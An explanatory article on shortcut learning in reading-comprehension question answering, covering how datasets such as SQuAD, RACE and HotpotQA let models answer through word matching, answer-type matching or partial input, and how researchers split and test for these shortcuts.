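# Shortcut learning in reading-comprehension question answering

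## Questions about a passage, shortcuts and anti-shortcut examples

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given passage. Researchers use it to measure how well a model understands language, because questions can cover almost anything a text conveys. Shortcut learning makes this measurement unreliable because the model gets right answers with a rule much simpler than reading, such as picking the only date in the passage when the question begins with "when". The rule then fails on other questions that people find no harder.

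Reading-comprehension datasets ask for different kinds of answers. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists four: a span of words in the passage, a choice among given options, a blank to fill and free text. Answering with a span is called extractive question answering, and much of the controlled research on shortcuts uses it.

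### From question to span

An extractive model receives the question and the passage, both cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each passage token, it computes the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. The start probabilities sum to one over the passage, and so do the end probabilities. The answer is usually the span whose start and end probabilities have the highest product, provided that the end does not come before the start. A passage of 100 tokens contains 5,050 possible spans, so random guessing rarely succeeds.

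Training uses examples in which a person has marked the right span. If that span starts at token *s* and ends at token *e*, the cross-entropy loss for the example is

loss = −log p_start(*s*) − log p_end(*e*).

If a model gives the right start a probability of 0.8 and the right end a probability of 0.5, its loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.92. The loss would be zero if both probabilities were 1. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained their models with this kind of loss in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, and for multiple-choice questions they applied cross-entropy to a single probability distribution over the four options.

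The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the marked answer's position. A start probability of 0.8 gives the same loss whether the model relied on the sentence's meaning or on its place in the passage, so the loss does not favor comprehension over a simpler rule that produces the same span.

Two scores are customary, and both come from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*. Exact match is the percentage of predictions that equal one of the reference answers, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered collections of words and combines precision (the share of predicted words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of reference words that occur in the prediction):

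F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". The reference has four words after the article "the" is removed. Both predicted words occur in it, so precision is 1, and they make up half of it, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used, and the score for a dataset is the mean over its questions.

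Rajpurkar and colleagues took the pair of phrases above from disagreements between human annotators, who scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most of the mismatches came from such optional words, and few from real disagreement about the answer. F1 gives partial credit despite those differences, but it also gives partial credit for some plain errors. An answer of "12 May 1911" where the reference has "12 June 1911" also earns 0.67. A model can therefore earn some F1 by picking a wrong span of the right type.

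### The datasets and the models

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Later experiments mostly use version 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight each answer. They asked for hard questions in the workers' own words and disabled copying from the paragraph, so they evidently foresaw that questions repeating the text would be too easy.

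In SQuAD, the person writing the question has just read the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) instead uses real Google search queries. An annotator receives a query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marks a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer, if the page contains them. The training set has 307,373 examples. Because some pages contain no answer, *Span Selection Pre-training for Question Answering* (2019) describes a model for this dataset whose final layer predicts whether the question is answerable, as well as where the answer starts and ends.

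RACE and ReClor are multiple-choice datasets with four options per question, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. ReClor (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 logical-reasoning questions from graduate and law-school admission tests and practice exams. For HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that need both. The dataset has about 113,000 questions, and the answer to most of them is a span of text.

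The experiments repeatedly use four models. BiDAF, which Seo and colleagues published in 2017, is the oldest and simplest. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are pre-trained language models: researchers first train them on large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune them (train them further) on a question-answering dataset. Yu and colleagues judged that by 2020 such models had nearly saturated most of the popular reading-comprehension datasets. BERT and RoBERTa share an architecture, so when they behave differently after the same fine-tuning, Shinoda and colleagues look for the cause in their parameter values before fine-tuning.

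### Shortcuts and intended solutions

The general idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy problem. A small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same arrangement very well, but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned to use the location of the objects and ignore what they look like.

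Geirhos and colleagues place such rules in nested sets. Of all the rules a model could follow, only some fit the training data. Fewer also work on an ordinary test set, which contains new examples from the same source because one collection is split at random into training and test parts. Fewer still work on data from a different source. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails on data from a different source. The intended solution works on both, in the way the makers of the task had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the beholder, although people usually have firm expectations. For stars and moons, they expect the rule to use shape.

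*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from SQuAD of how a model can answer a question about a passage without the expected comprehension. The question asks when the *Scholastic* magazine came out. To answer it by comprehension, a reader has to recognize that "come out" and "begun" describe the same event and that the passage uses several names for one periodical. But "September 1876" is the only expression of time in the passage, so a model that looks for a time whenever a question starts with "when" also gets the answer. Lai and colleagues call questions that can be answered with such a trick "shortcut questions" and those that can't "challenging" questions.

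These labels describe the question, not how a model reached its answer. A model that understood the passage perfectly would also answer "September 1876", so Lai and colleagues consider a model to have learned shortcuts only when it gets most shortcut questions right and does worse on questions that need the harder skill.

### Splitting a dataset by a fixed rule

To compare the two kinds of question one has to tell them apart, and datasets do not come with labels for this. Shinoda and colleagues write a small rule-based function for each shortcut *k*. Applied to a dataset *D*, the function sorts the examples into $D_k$, the shortcut examples that *k* solves, and $\overline{D_k}$, the anti-shortcut examples that it does not. For extractive datasets they use three functions:

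- **Position.** An example belongs to $D_k$ if the answer lies in the first sentence of the passage.
- **Word.** An example belongs to $D_k$ if the answer lies in the sentence most similar to the question, meaning the one that shares with it the longest unbroken run of words.
- **Type.** An example belongs to $D_k$ if the passage contains only one named entity of the answer's type, for instance one person or one date.

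The table gives five passages for an invented question, "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?", and all of them support the answer "Marta Lindqvist". All three rules work on the first passage. On each of the next three, one rule fails and the other two work. On the last, all three fail.

| Passage | First sentence | Most similar sentence | Only person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Lindqvist designed the Harrow Bridge in 1911. The river is at its narrowest in Harrow. Trams and carts share the roadway. | works | works | works |
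| The river is at its narrowest in Harrow. Marta Lindqvist designed the Harrow Bridge in 1911. Trams and carts share the roadway. | fails | works | works |
| Marta Lindqvist drew up the plans for the Harrow Bridge in 1911. A local firm designed the Harrow Bridge lamps. Trams and carts share the roadway. | works | fails | works |
| Marta Lindqvist designed the Harrow Bridge in 1911. Owen Pryce opened it to traffic. Trams and carts share the roadway. | works | works | fails |
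| The river is at its narrowest in Harrow. Marta Lindqvist drew up the plans for the Harrow Bridge in 1911. Owen Pryce designed the Harrow Bridge lamps. | fails | fails | fails |

In the third passage, the sentence about the lamps shares four consecutive words with the question ("designed the Harrow Bridge"), while the sentence with the answer shares only three. In the last passage, a model that picks the sentence most similar to the question and returns the person named there answers "Owen Pryce". A human reader has to connect "drew up the plans" with "designed" and notice that designing the lamps is different from designing the bridge, but both are easy.

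The position and word rules find a sentence, but the model must still find the answer span inside it. This second step can be hard. The logistic regression model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for SQuAD picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but reached only 51.0% F1. Calling an example "solvable" by one of these rules therefore means only that the rule narrows the search to the right sentence.

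The type rule covers only answers that are named entities. Shinoda and colleagues leave examples with other answers, such as "property damage", out of both halves. Rajpurkar and colleagues classify 47.6% of SQuAD answers as something other than dates, numbers or names, so roughly half of the dataset may fall outside this split.

Membership in $\overline{D_k}$ also depends on *k*. The second passage in the table is an anti-shortcut example for the position rule but a shortcut example for the other two, so a model can use either of those to answer correctly without understanding the passage. Shinoda and colleagues address this by intersecting the sets. To see whether a model has learned the position rule, they test it on examples in $D_{Position}$ that lie outside both $D_{Word}$ and $D_{Type}$. A model may still be able to answer examples on which all three rules fail by using a fourth rule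 that nobody has described.

An older way of splitting uses a partial-input model, which sees only part of each example, so nobody has to name the rule. Yu and colleagues trained models on ReClor's answer options without the passages or questions, then put the test questions that these models could answer into an EASY set and the rest into a HARD set. This method can catch regularities that no researcher has thought of. But Shinoda and colleagues object that the split depends on which model is trained and on the random numbers used to start the training. A fixed rule gives everyone the same split, though it finds only the shortcut one was looking for.

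### How the overall score hides a failure

Suppose that a test set has *N* examples and that the model earns a score $x_i$ on example *i*, either 0 or 1 for exact match or a fraction for F1. The overall score is the sum of the $x_i$ divided by *N*. Since every example lies in exactly one of $D_k$ and $\overline{D_k}$, the sum breaks into two parts. Multiply and divide each part by the number of examples in it, and the overall score becomes

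$S = \pi \, S_k + (1 - \pi) \, \overline{S_k}$,

where $\pi$ is the share of shortcut examples in the test set, $S_k$ the mean score on them and $\overline{S_k}$ the mean score on the anti-shortcut examples. The identity needs no assumption about the model. It does need a score that is a mean over examples, which both exact match and the F1 of Rajpurkar and colleagues are, and a split that covers the whole set. For the type rule, it holds only within the examples that the rule sorts.

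Now take an invented test set of 1,000 questions, 900 of which a shortcut solves. Model A relies on the shortcut and scores 95% on those 900 and 30% on the other 100. Model B reads, less brilliantly but evenly, and scores 88% on both. Their overall scores are

- Model A: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5%
- Model B: 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 88 = 88.0%

Model A ranks first, although it fails 70 of the 100 questions where the shortcut doesn't help. If the test set had equal numbers of questions where the shortcut helps and where it doesn't, Model A would score 62.5% and Model B would still score 88%.

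Nobody could have seen this from the overall score alone. A model would score 88.5% on this test set if it got 0% on the anti-shortcut questions and 98.3% on the others, or if it got 100% and 87.2%. Each point gained or lost on the anti-shortcut questions changes the total by a tenth of a point, which is easy to mistake for noise. The average training loss is weighted the same way, so a rule that works on nine examples in ten also removes most of the loss.

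Reporting $S_k$ and $\overline{S_k}$ separately shows the failure, but a gap between them does not prove that the model uses the shortcut. Passages that mention several people may be harder for human readers too. One way to check is to give people both groups of questions. Yu and colleagues did this with ReClor and found that graduate students did about equally well on EASY and HARD questions, while the pre-trained models did well on EASY and came close to guessing on HARD. Lai and colleagues went further and built two versions of each question, one with a shortcut and one without, keeping topic, style and answer nearly constant so that the shortcut is the main difference.

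### Anti-shortcut, adversarial and out-of-distribution examples

The terms "adversarial" and "out-of-distribution" often appear next to "anti-shortcut", but they describe different properties of an example. An example is anti-shortcut for a given rule if it is valid and the rule gets it wrong. Ho and colleagues define an adversarial example as one designed to mislead models but not humans. An out-of-distribution example comes from data gathered differently from the training data.

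An ordinary SQuAD test question whose answer is in the fourth sentence is an anti-shortcut example for the position rule, even though it comes from the same source as the training data and nobody designed it to mislead. In the stars-and-moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, the shortcut worked for every picture in the ordinary test set, so only a new kind of picture could expose it. Question-answering shortcuts usually work for many examples but not all, so researchers can expose them by splitting the ordinary test set into examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. When researchers deliberately train a model only on questions with the answer in the first sentence, the rest of SQuAD is also out-of-distribution for that model.

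A shortcut can still work when the test passages come from a new source. If a model has learned to look for the answer in the first sentence, and the new test consists of news reports that open with the main fact, its score may stay high. Geirhos and colleagues point out more generally that a model carries over to new data if the features it relies on are still there. A good result on an out-of-distribution test is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut unless we know how many of the new examples the shortcut solves.

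Adversarial examples can miss a particular shortcut too. The attacks that Ho and colleagues survey include a 2018 set of rules by Ribeiro and colleagues that alter a few characters of the question but keep its meaning. Such a change may cause a model to answer wrongly, but the answer stays in the same sentence, so the position rule still solves any example it solved before the attack.

All three descriptions can also fit one example. Ho and colleagues recount that in 2017 Jia and Liang inserted distractor sentences into SQuAD passages, and the models of the time failed on many of the altered passages. When such a sentence shares more words with the question than the answer sentence does, the word rule fails. Jia and Liang also meant the sentence to mislead, and it appeared in no Wikipedia article. The passage must still contain the correct answer after the insertion. Geirhos and colleagues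 require any good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, and the same requirement applies here, because deleting the answer from a passage would make every shortcut fail without testing any of them.

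## Matching words, matching answer types and reading part of the input

The word and type rules work on SQuAD largely because of how its questions were written. People who write a question with the passage in front of them tend to borrow its words. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked the crowdworkers not to, but an instruction alone seems to do little. The annotators for *SelQA* (2016) also had to use their own words. The researchers expected them to repeat the passage's vocabulary anyway, so they also had them paraphrase their questions in different terms. *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* (2021) calls this overlap in wording a shortcoming of SQuAD and reports that its own annotators used synonyms and changed the syntax wherever they could.

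*TyDi QA* (2020) attributes the borrowing to priming, the tendency to reuse the words and grammar of a sentence one has just read. People who have never seen the answer cannot copy its wording, so several datasets separate asking from answering. Natural Questions uses search queries. TriviaQA takes its questions from trivia websites and pairs them with documents found afterward. For NewsQA, one group of crowdworkers wrote questions from the headline and summary of a news story, and another group looked for the answers in the full text. In *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), 25 people wrote questions that a paper's title and abstract could not answer, and 51 people answered them from the whole paper.

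According to *TyDi QA*, models had mostly solved the datasets whose question writers saw the answer, such as SQuAD, while Natural Questions and similar datasets remained largely unsolved in 2020. But these datasets also differ in other ways, such as text length, since a model for Natural Questions normally has to search a whole web page. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) gave BERT only the paragraph containing the long answer, and it scored 73.5 F1, close to its 75.6 on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions. Much of the extra difficulty therefore seems to come from the length of the text, and less from the origin of the questions.

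### Word matching

A model can find the right sentence in a passage by choosing the one that contains the most words from the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, sorted questions by whether the correct answer appeared in that sentence. They reduced words to their stems and ignored common function words when counting. Shinoda and colleagues later looked for the longest unbroken run of shared words instead, so the two methods can classify the same question differently.

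One of their SQuAD examples asks, "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The first sentence of the passage says that hackers targeted Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and released confidential e-mails. That sentence shares "hackers", "Sony", "Pictures" and "e-mail" with the question. The next two sentences, about film memos and a statement by a production company, share almost no words with it. A system could find the answer by choosing the sentence with the most shared words and taking the only date in it, November 2014.

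The table shows how often the rule finds the answer sentence in three extractive datasets, and how BiDAF scored in 2018 on the two groups of questions.

| Dataset | What the question writer had seen | Sentences per passage | Answer in the most similar sentence | BiDAF F1 if it is | BiDAF F1 if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | the paragraph | 5.2 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | headline and summary | 30.3 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 |
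| TriviaQA | no passage | 28.5 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 |

Word matching finds the answer more often than picking a sentence at random in all three datasets, even in TriviaQA, where the question writers had no text to copy from. The rule succeeds most often in SQuAD, where the writers saw the passage, but a random pick also does best there. A SQuAD paragraph has only about five sentences, so a random pick would find the answer roughly 19% of the time, compared with 3% or 4% in the other two datasets. A question about St. Kazimierz Church has to name the church, and the sentence that answers it usually does too, so careful writing can reduce the overlap only so far. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) found that 53% of words overlapped between question and passage in SQuAD, compared with 46% in a dataset of questions meant to require inference.

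### Type matching

Type matching alone can answer a question only when the passage contains a single expression of the type that the question word calls for. Sugawara and colleagues checked by hand how often this happens. In SQuAD, it was true of 7 out of 30 questions from their easy group and 3 out of 30 from their hard group, which works out to about a fifth of the whole dataset. In NewsQA, where passages are about 700 words long, the counts were 3 and 1. These samples are small, but they suggest that type matching alone is enough for a minority of questions. More often it leaves a few candidates, and word matching chooses between them.

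Sen and Saffari wrote a type-matching program that returns the first named entity in the passage whose type fits the question word: a person for "who", a date for "when" and a location for "where". For "what", it accepts an organization, an event or a work of art. The program scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 and 35.9 on Natural Questions, 40% and 49% of BERT's scores, but only 11.3 on NewsQA. Returning the first person in every passage, whatever the question, scored 26.7 on SQuAD 2.0. These scores probably overstate somewhat how well the rules find answers. All five datasets in the study contain unanswerable questions, and a program that returns nothing because it finds no entity of the right type may get credit for recognizing that a question is unanswerable.

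### A model built from the two rules

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, asked how well matching words and matching answer types would work together. Their example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage gives three ranges of years, for two palaces and the church. Type matching narrows the choice to those three, and the answer, 1688–1692, is the one right next to the words "St. Kazimierz Church". Word matching has to consider distance here, because counting shared words in each sentence would select the wrong one. In the abridged passage they print, the opening sentence shares four question words ("building", "activity", "occurred" and "churches"), while the sentence with the dates shares three.

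Their simplest model gives every span of up to ten words, from start *s* to end *e*, the score

g(*s*, *e*) = g_type(*s*, *e*) + g_context(*s*, *e*).

For the type score, the model takes the question word, or the first noun phrase after "what" or "which", as the answer type, and a small neural network scores how well the span and the five words on either side of it fit that type. For the context score, each passage word gets two numbers. The first is 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The second gives more weight to question words that are rare in the passage, and also counts words of similar meaning. If it counted only exact matches, it would be the word's frequency in the question divided by its frequency in the passage, so a question word found once in the passage would count ten times as much as one found ten times. The model averages each number over the 5, 10 and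 20 words to the left and right of the span, then adds up the resulting 12 averages with learned weights. It uses no other information about the question and ignores word order.

It scored 56.2 F1 on SQuAD's development set, five points more than the logistic regression of Rajpurkar and colleagues, which used many hand-made features. On NewsQA it scored 37.6. The best systems were about 20 points ahead, so the two rules in this simple form do not explain everything models could do in 2017.

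FastQA, the second model of Weissenborn and colleagues, closed most of that gap. It replaces the averages with a recurrent network that processes the passage word by word in both directions, but it omits the elaborate layer that other systems of the time used to compare the question with the passage. It scored 58.2 F1 when question words were not marked in the passage, and 71.8 when each passage word carried one extra bit indicating whether it also occurred in the question. The complete model reached 77.1 on the test set, against 77.3 for BiDAF. The gain of nearly 14 points from the extra bit shows how much matching identical words contributes, although some of it may arise because, without the bit, the network processes the passage with no information about the question, so its representation of the passage has to serve every possible question.

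Weissenborn and colleagues then looked at individual answers. The two rules covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and applying them could directly explain 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence of a shortcut, because a model that read the passage well would also give the correct answers but would be less likely to make these mistakes. For instance, FastQA failed when asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature. The passage gives one date for the record high and another for the record low. Both dates have the right type and appear among the right words, and only the structure of the sentence distinguishes them.

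### Cutting the question short

Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the beginning of each question. On SQuAD, where questions average 12 words, it scored 77.2 F1 with the whole question, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. It answered the Sony question correctly from the word "When" alone. BiDAF depended much less on the full question in QAngaroo, where questions are entries from a knowledge base, such as "country_of_citizenship" followed by a name. Removing the name lowered its score only from 49.3 to 47.5, so it could evidently pick a country from the passage without the name of the person.

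They then combined both tests, counting a question as hard if the model scored zero when given only its first two words and the answer lay outside the most similar sentence. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions met both conditions, and BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on them. Part of this drop comes from how the questions were selected. If a model guesses a multiple-choice answer correctly from two words, it will often repeat that guess when given the full question, and the procedure removes those questions from the hard group. This would explain why their multiple-choice model scored 4.3% on the hard questions in the MCTest dataset, where random guessing would score 25%.

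However, the hard questions do require different skills from the easy ones. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 questions from each group without knowing which group they came from. Among the valid SQuAD questions, 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones required only word matching, while 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones required background knowledge. The hard questions were valid about as often as the easy ones, so their difficulty does not come from faulty annotation.

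Two years later, Sen and Saffari repeated the test with BERT, again training on full questions and shortening only the test questions.

| Dataset | No question | First word | First half | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |

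About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions have no answer, so a model that always replies "no answer" gets about 50%. Sen and Saffari also point to these questions to explain why BERT scores higher with no question than with half of one. A fairer measure of type matching is how much BERT's score rises when it sees the first word of the question instead of no question. The gain is only 1.4 points in TriviaQA but 17.6 in Natural Questions, where it brings BERT to 68% of its full score. Type matching therefore seems to help a great deal in Natural Questions, even though its questions are real queries whose writers had no passage to copy from. Hiding the passage from the writer doesn't prevent type matching, because the paragraph may still contain few people or dates to choose from.

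Sen and Saffari also replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passages. BERT trained on this data still scored 32.1 F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions, compared with 78.5 when trained on clean data. They conclude that some questions must be trivially answerable. That may be true, but the other 10% of the answerable training questions kept their correct answers, and a pre-trained model could learn something useful from those thousands of examples.

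### Removing the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed either the question or the passage in both training and testing. For a passage-only model, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question. For a question-only model, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. If such a model does well, the dataset must contain regularities unrelated to the missing part.

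Models given only part of the input did well on several datasets. Who-did-What asks for a person's name missing from a news report, with 3.5 candidates on average. A model that had the accompanying article but the wrong question chose correctly 52.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the full model. The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and supplies the 20 preceding sentences as the passage. When the missing word was a verb, a question-only model scored 55.7%, compared with 52.5% for the same model with the story. This also shows that the full model was weak, since it had the story as well as the question. On one of the 20 artificial tasks in bAbI, a model scored 91% without the passage and 93% with it.

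The results on SQuAD were very different. QANet, one of the best systems at the time, scored 79.1 F1 with the full input, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed". A year earlier, Weissenborn and colleagues had found that matching words and answer types could account for most of what a leading model did on the same dataset. Both findings are correct. Word matching requires both the question and the passage, so tests that remove either one cannot detect it.

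In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by altering the input more selectively. They devised 12 alterations, each aimed at one skill, and tested a large version of BERT on ten datasets. If the model answers a question correctly both before and after an alteration, they conclude that the question does not require that skill. If it fails after the alteration, they conclude nothing, because another model might succeed.

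On SQuAD 1.1, BERT scored 91.5 F1 with intact passages and 90.3 with the sentences in random order. It scored 68.5 with only the sentence most similar to the question, and 62.1 with the words shuffled within each sentence. When Sugawara and colleagues also trained the model on sentences with shuffled words, it reached 82.4. The word shuffling preserved some local order. To keep the answer whole, they moved blocks of words as long as the answer, so for a three-word answer, many three-word phrases survived.

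Their most revealing alteration replaced every word with its part of speech and a number. "Virgin Mary", for example, became two numbered nouns, which kept the same numbers wherever they appeared in the passage or the question. This removed the words' meanings and left only grammar and the matches between words in the question and passage. BERT still scored 61.2 F1 after training on such text, so word matching with a little syntax is enough for a large part of SQuAD. The researchers also inspected 20 altered questions and judged that people could solve 14 of them.

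### Answering from the options

Multiple-choice questions allow another shortcut, because the options themselves may give the answer away. In the same experiments, BERT answered 68.8% of RACE questions correctly with the full input, 41.0% without the passage and 34.9% with neither passage nor question. Guessing would give 25%. The ten points above chance in the last case must come from the wording of the options. A model trained on options alone might well score higher than 34.9%, since Sugawara and colleagues trained this one on complete examples. Adding the question raised accuracy by another six points, but this need not be the same kind of flaw, because a well-informed reader can sometimes answer an exam question from general knowledge. Sugawara and colleagues suggest testing on fictional texts for this reason.

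Models could also answer ReClor's EASY questions from the options alone. Graduate students found these questions no easier than the HARD ones, so whatever helps the models is of little use to people.

Models lose surprisingly little accuracy when they are given the passage and options but not the full question. BERT still got 56.7% on RACE when the question was reduced to words such as "what" and "how". *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* reports a very small drop for a smaller BERT with no question at all, and suggests that the model matches words in the passage with words in the options instead of the question. This may also explain a result from the 2019 study of Sugawara and colleagues, who took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and scrambled all the words of each passage. The model still got 15 right, whereas the human annotators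 found only 6 of them solvable.

### What a partial-input score can prove

Ho and colleagues infer from good results on partial input that models used shortcuts in the data they were given. This is hard to dispute for a model that saw only part of the input, but a model given the full input could have reached the same answers to these questions by reading carefully.

The best evidence on this point comes from natural language inference, where a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, collected examples where such guesses succeed and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models that ignored the context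 would have kept the old label, but models trained on the full input were sensitive to the edits, so they had learned to use the context despite the strong cue in the hypothesis. Question answering needs a similar test before we can conclude the same there, but the result shows that a model may use its full input even when part of it is enough to guess the answer.

Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires cases where the cue points to a wrong answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, moves one cue and keeps everything else fixed, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. Sen and Saffari have roughly similar evidence for word matching. They trained five BERT models, each on a different dataset, and tested every model on all five test sets. The more words an answerable question shared with its passage, the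 more models answered it correctly. When a question was unanswerable, greater overlap meant that fewer models recognized there was no answer. A rule that looks for shared words predicts both results, and the second is hard to explain if high-overlap questions are simply easier. But they did not vary the overlap while holding the rest of the question fixed, so some other property of those questions could still be responsible.

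Low partial-input scores are just as easy to misread, and Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, name the favorable verdict on SQuAD as an example. They demonstrate the problem with an inference dataset that they rigged. Each premise receives one of the code words A, C or E, and each hypothesis receives B, D or F. The pairs AB, CD and EF mean that the premise implies the hypothesis, AF, CB and ED mean that it contradicts the hypothesis, and AD, CF and EB mean that it does neither. Each code word appears in one pair for each label, so a model given only the premise's code word or only the hypothesis's can't predict the label better than chance. A model given both can label every example correctly from the code words alone.

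Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on only the hypotheses of SNLI, a large inference dataset, and it labeled 70.1% of the test examples correctly. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first model missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera", and the model now correctly chose contradiction. In similar training examples, children were smiling at cameras. It is debatable whether this is a shortcut or knowledge about photographs, but no test of the hypothesis alone would have found it.

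A low score also depends on which model is tested. SWAG, a dataset in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence, uses wrong options selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT appeared soon after SWAG. In the 2019 study, Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG without the opening sentence that the options are supposed to continue, and it chose correctly 74.9% of the time. They suspect that BERT had an unfair advantage, because the language model that produced the options was trained on a collection of books also used to pre-train BERT.

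## Multi-hop questions that one paragraph can answer

A multi-hop question is meant to require facts from more than one place, with each fact being one "hop" toward the answer. In HotpotQA, every question comes with the two Wikipedia paragraphs its writer saw, called the gold paragraphs, and eight distractors. The distractors were selected automatically for having wording similar to the question's. About four in five questions are bridge questions, in which something named in one gold paragraph leads to the other. The rest ask for a comparison, such as which of two people was born first.

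One bridge question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in Congo protects. A reader should find the paragraph about the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then find in the bonobo paragraph that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can return the former name from that paragraph without identifying which animal lives in the reserve.

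A model can also skip a step by matching words. Another question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended steps are to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence about the Group contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can match it to the question without the first step.

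### Models that cannot combine paragraphs

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how well a model can answer HotpotQA questions when it reads each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, their BERT model gives an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph where that score is lowest. The model can't combine facts from different paragraphs, yet it reached 67.1 F1 on the validation set. BiDAF, which received all ten paragraphs together, scored 58.3, and the best entry on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.8 on the test set.

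People can also skip the first step. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs. A different group scored 82.1 on the same questions without seeing the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Min and colleagues then read 100 bridge questions to find out why.

| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both gold paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught. The distractors mention other universities. |
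| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position. |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, with a description of him that nobody needs, since the company had one founder. |
| One paragraph, because there is only one step | 8% | The release date of an album. |

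The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Comparison questions were less open to this shortcut. On those that clearly needed both paragraphs, the one-paragraph model did about as well as guessing between the two candidates.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, went further and had a model choose a sentence while seeing only one at a time, counting it as correct if the chosen sentence contained the answer. A version of BiDAF succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. This probably overstates how many questions it could answer, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers. Chen and Durrett point out that a stronger relative of BiDAF with the full passage scored slightly lower, at 56.5 F1, but that model had to mark the exact answer span, so the two scores are hard to compare.

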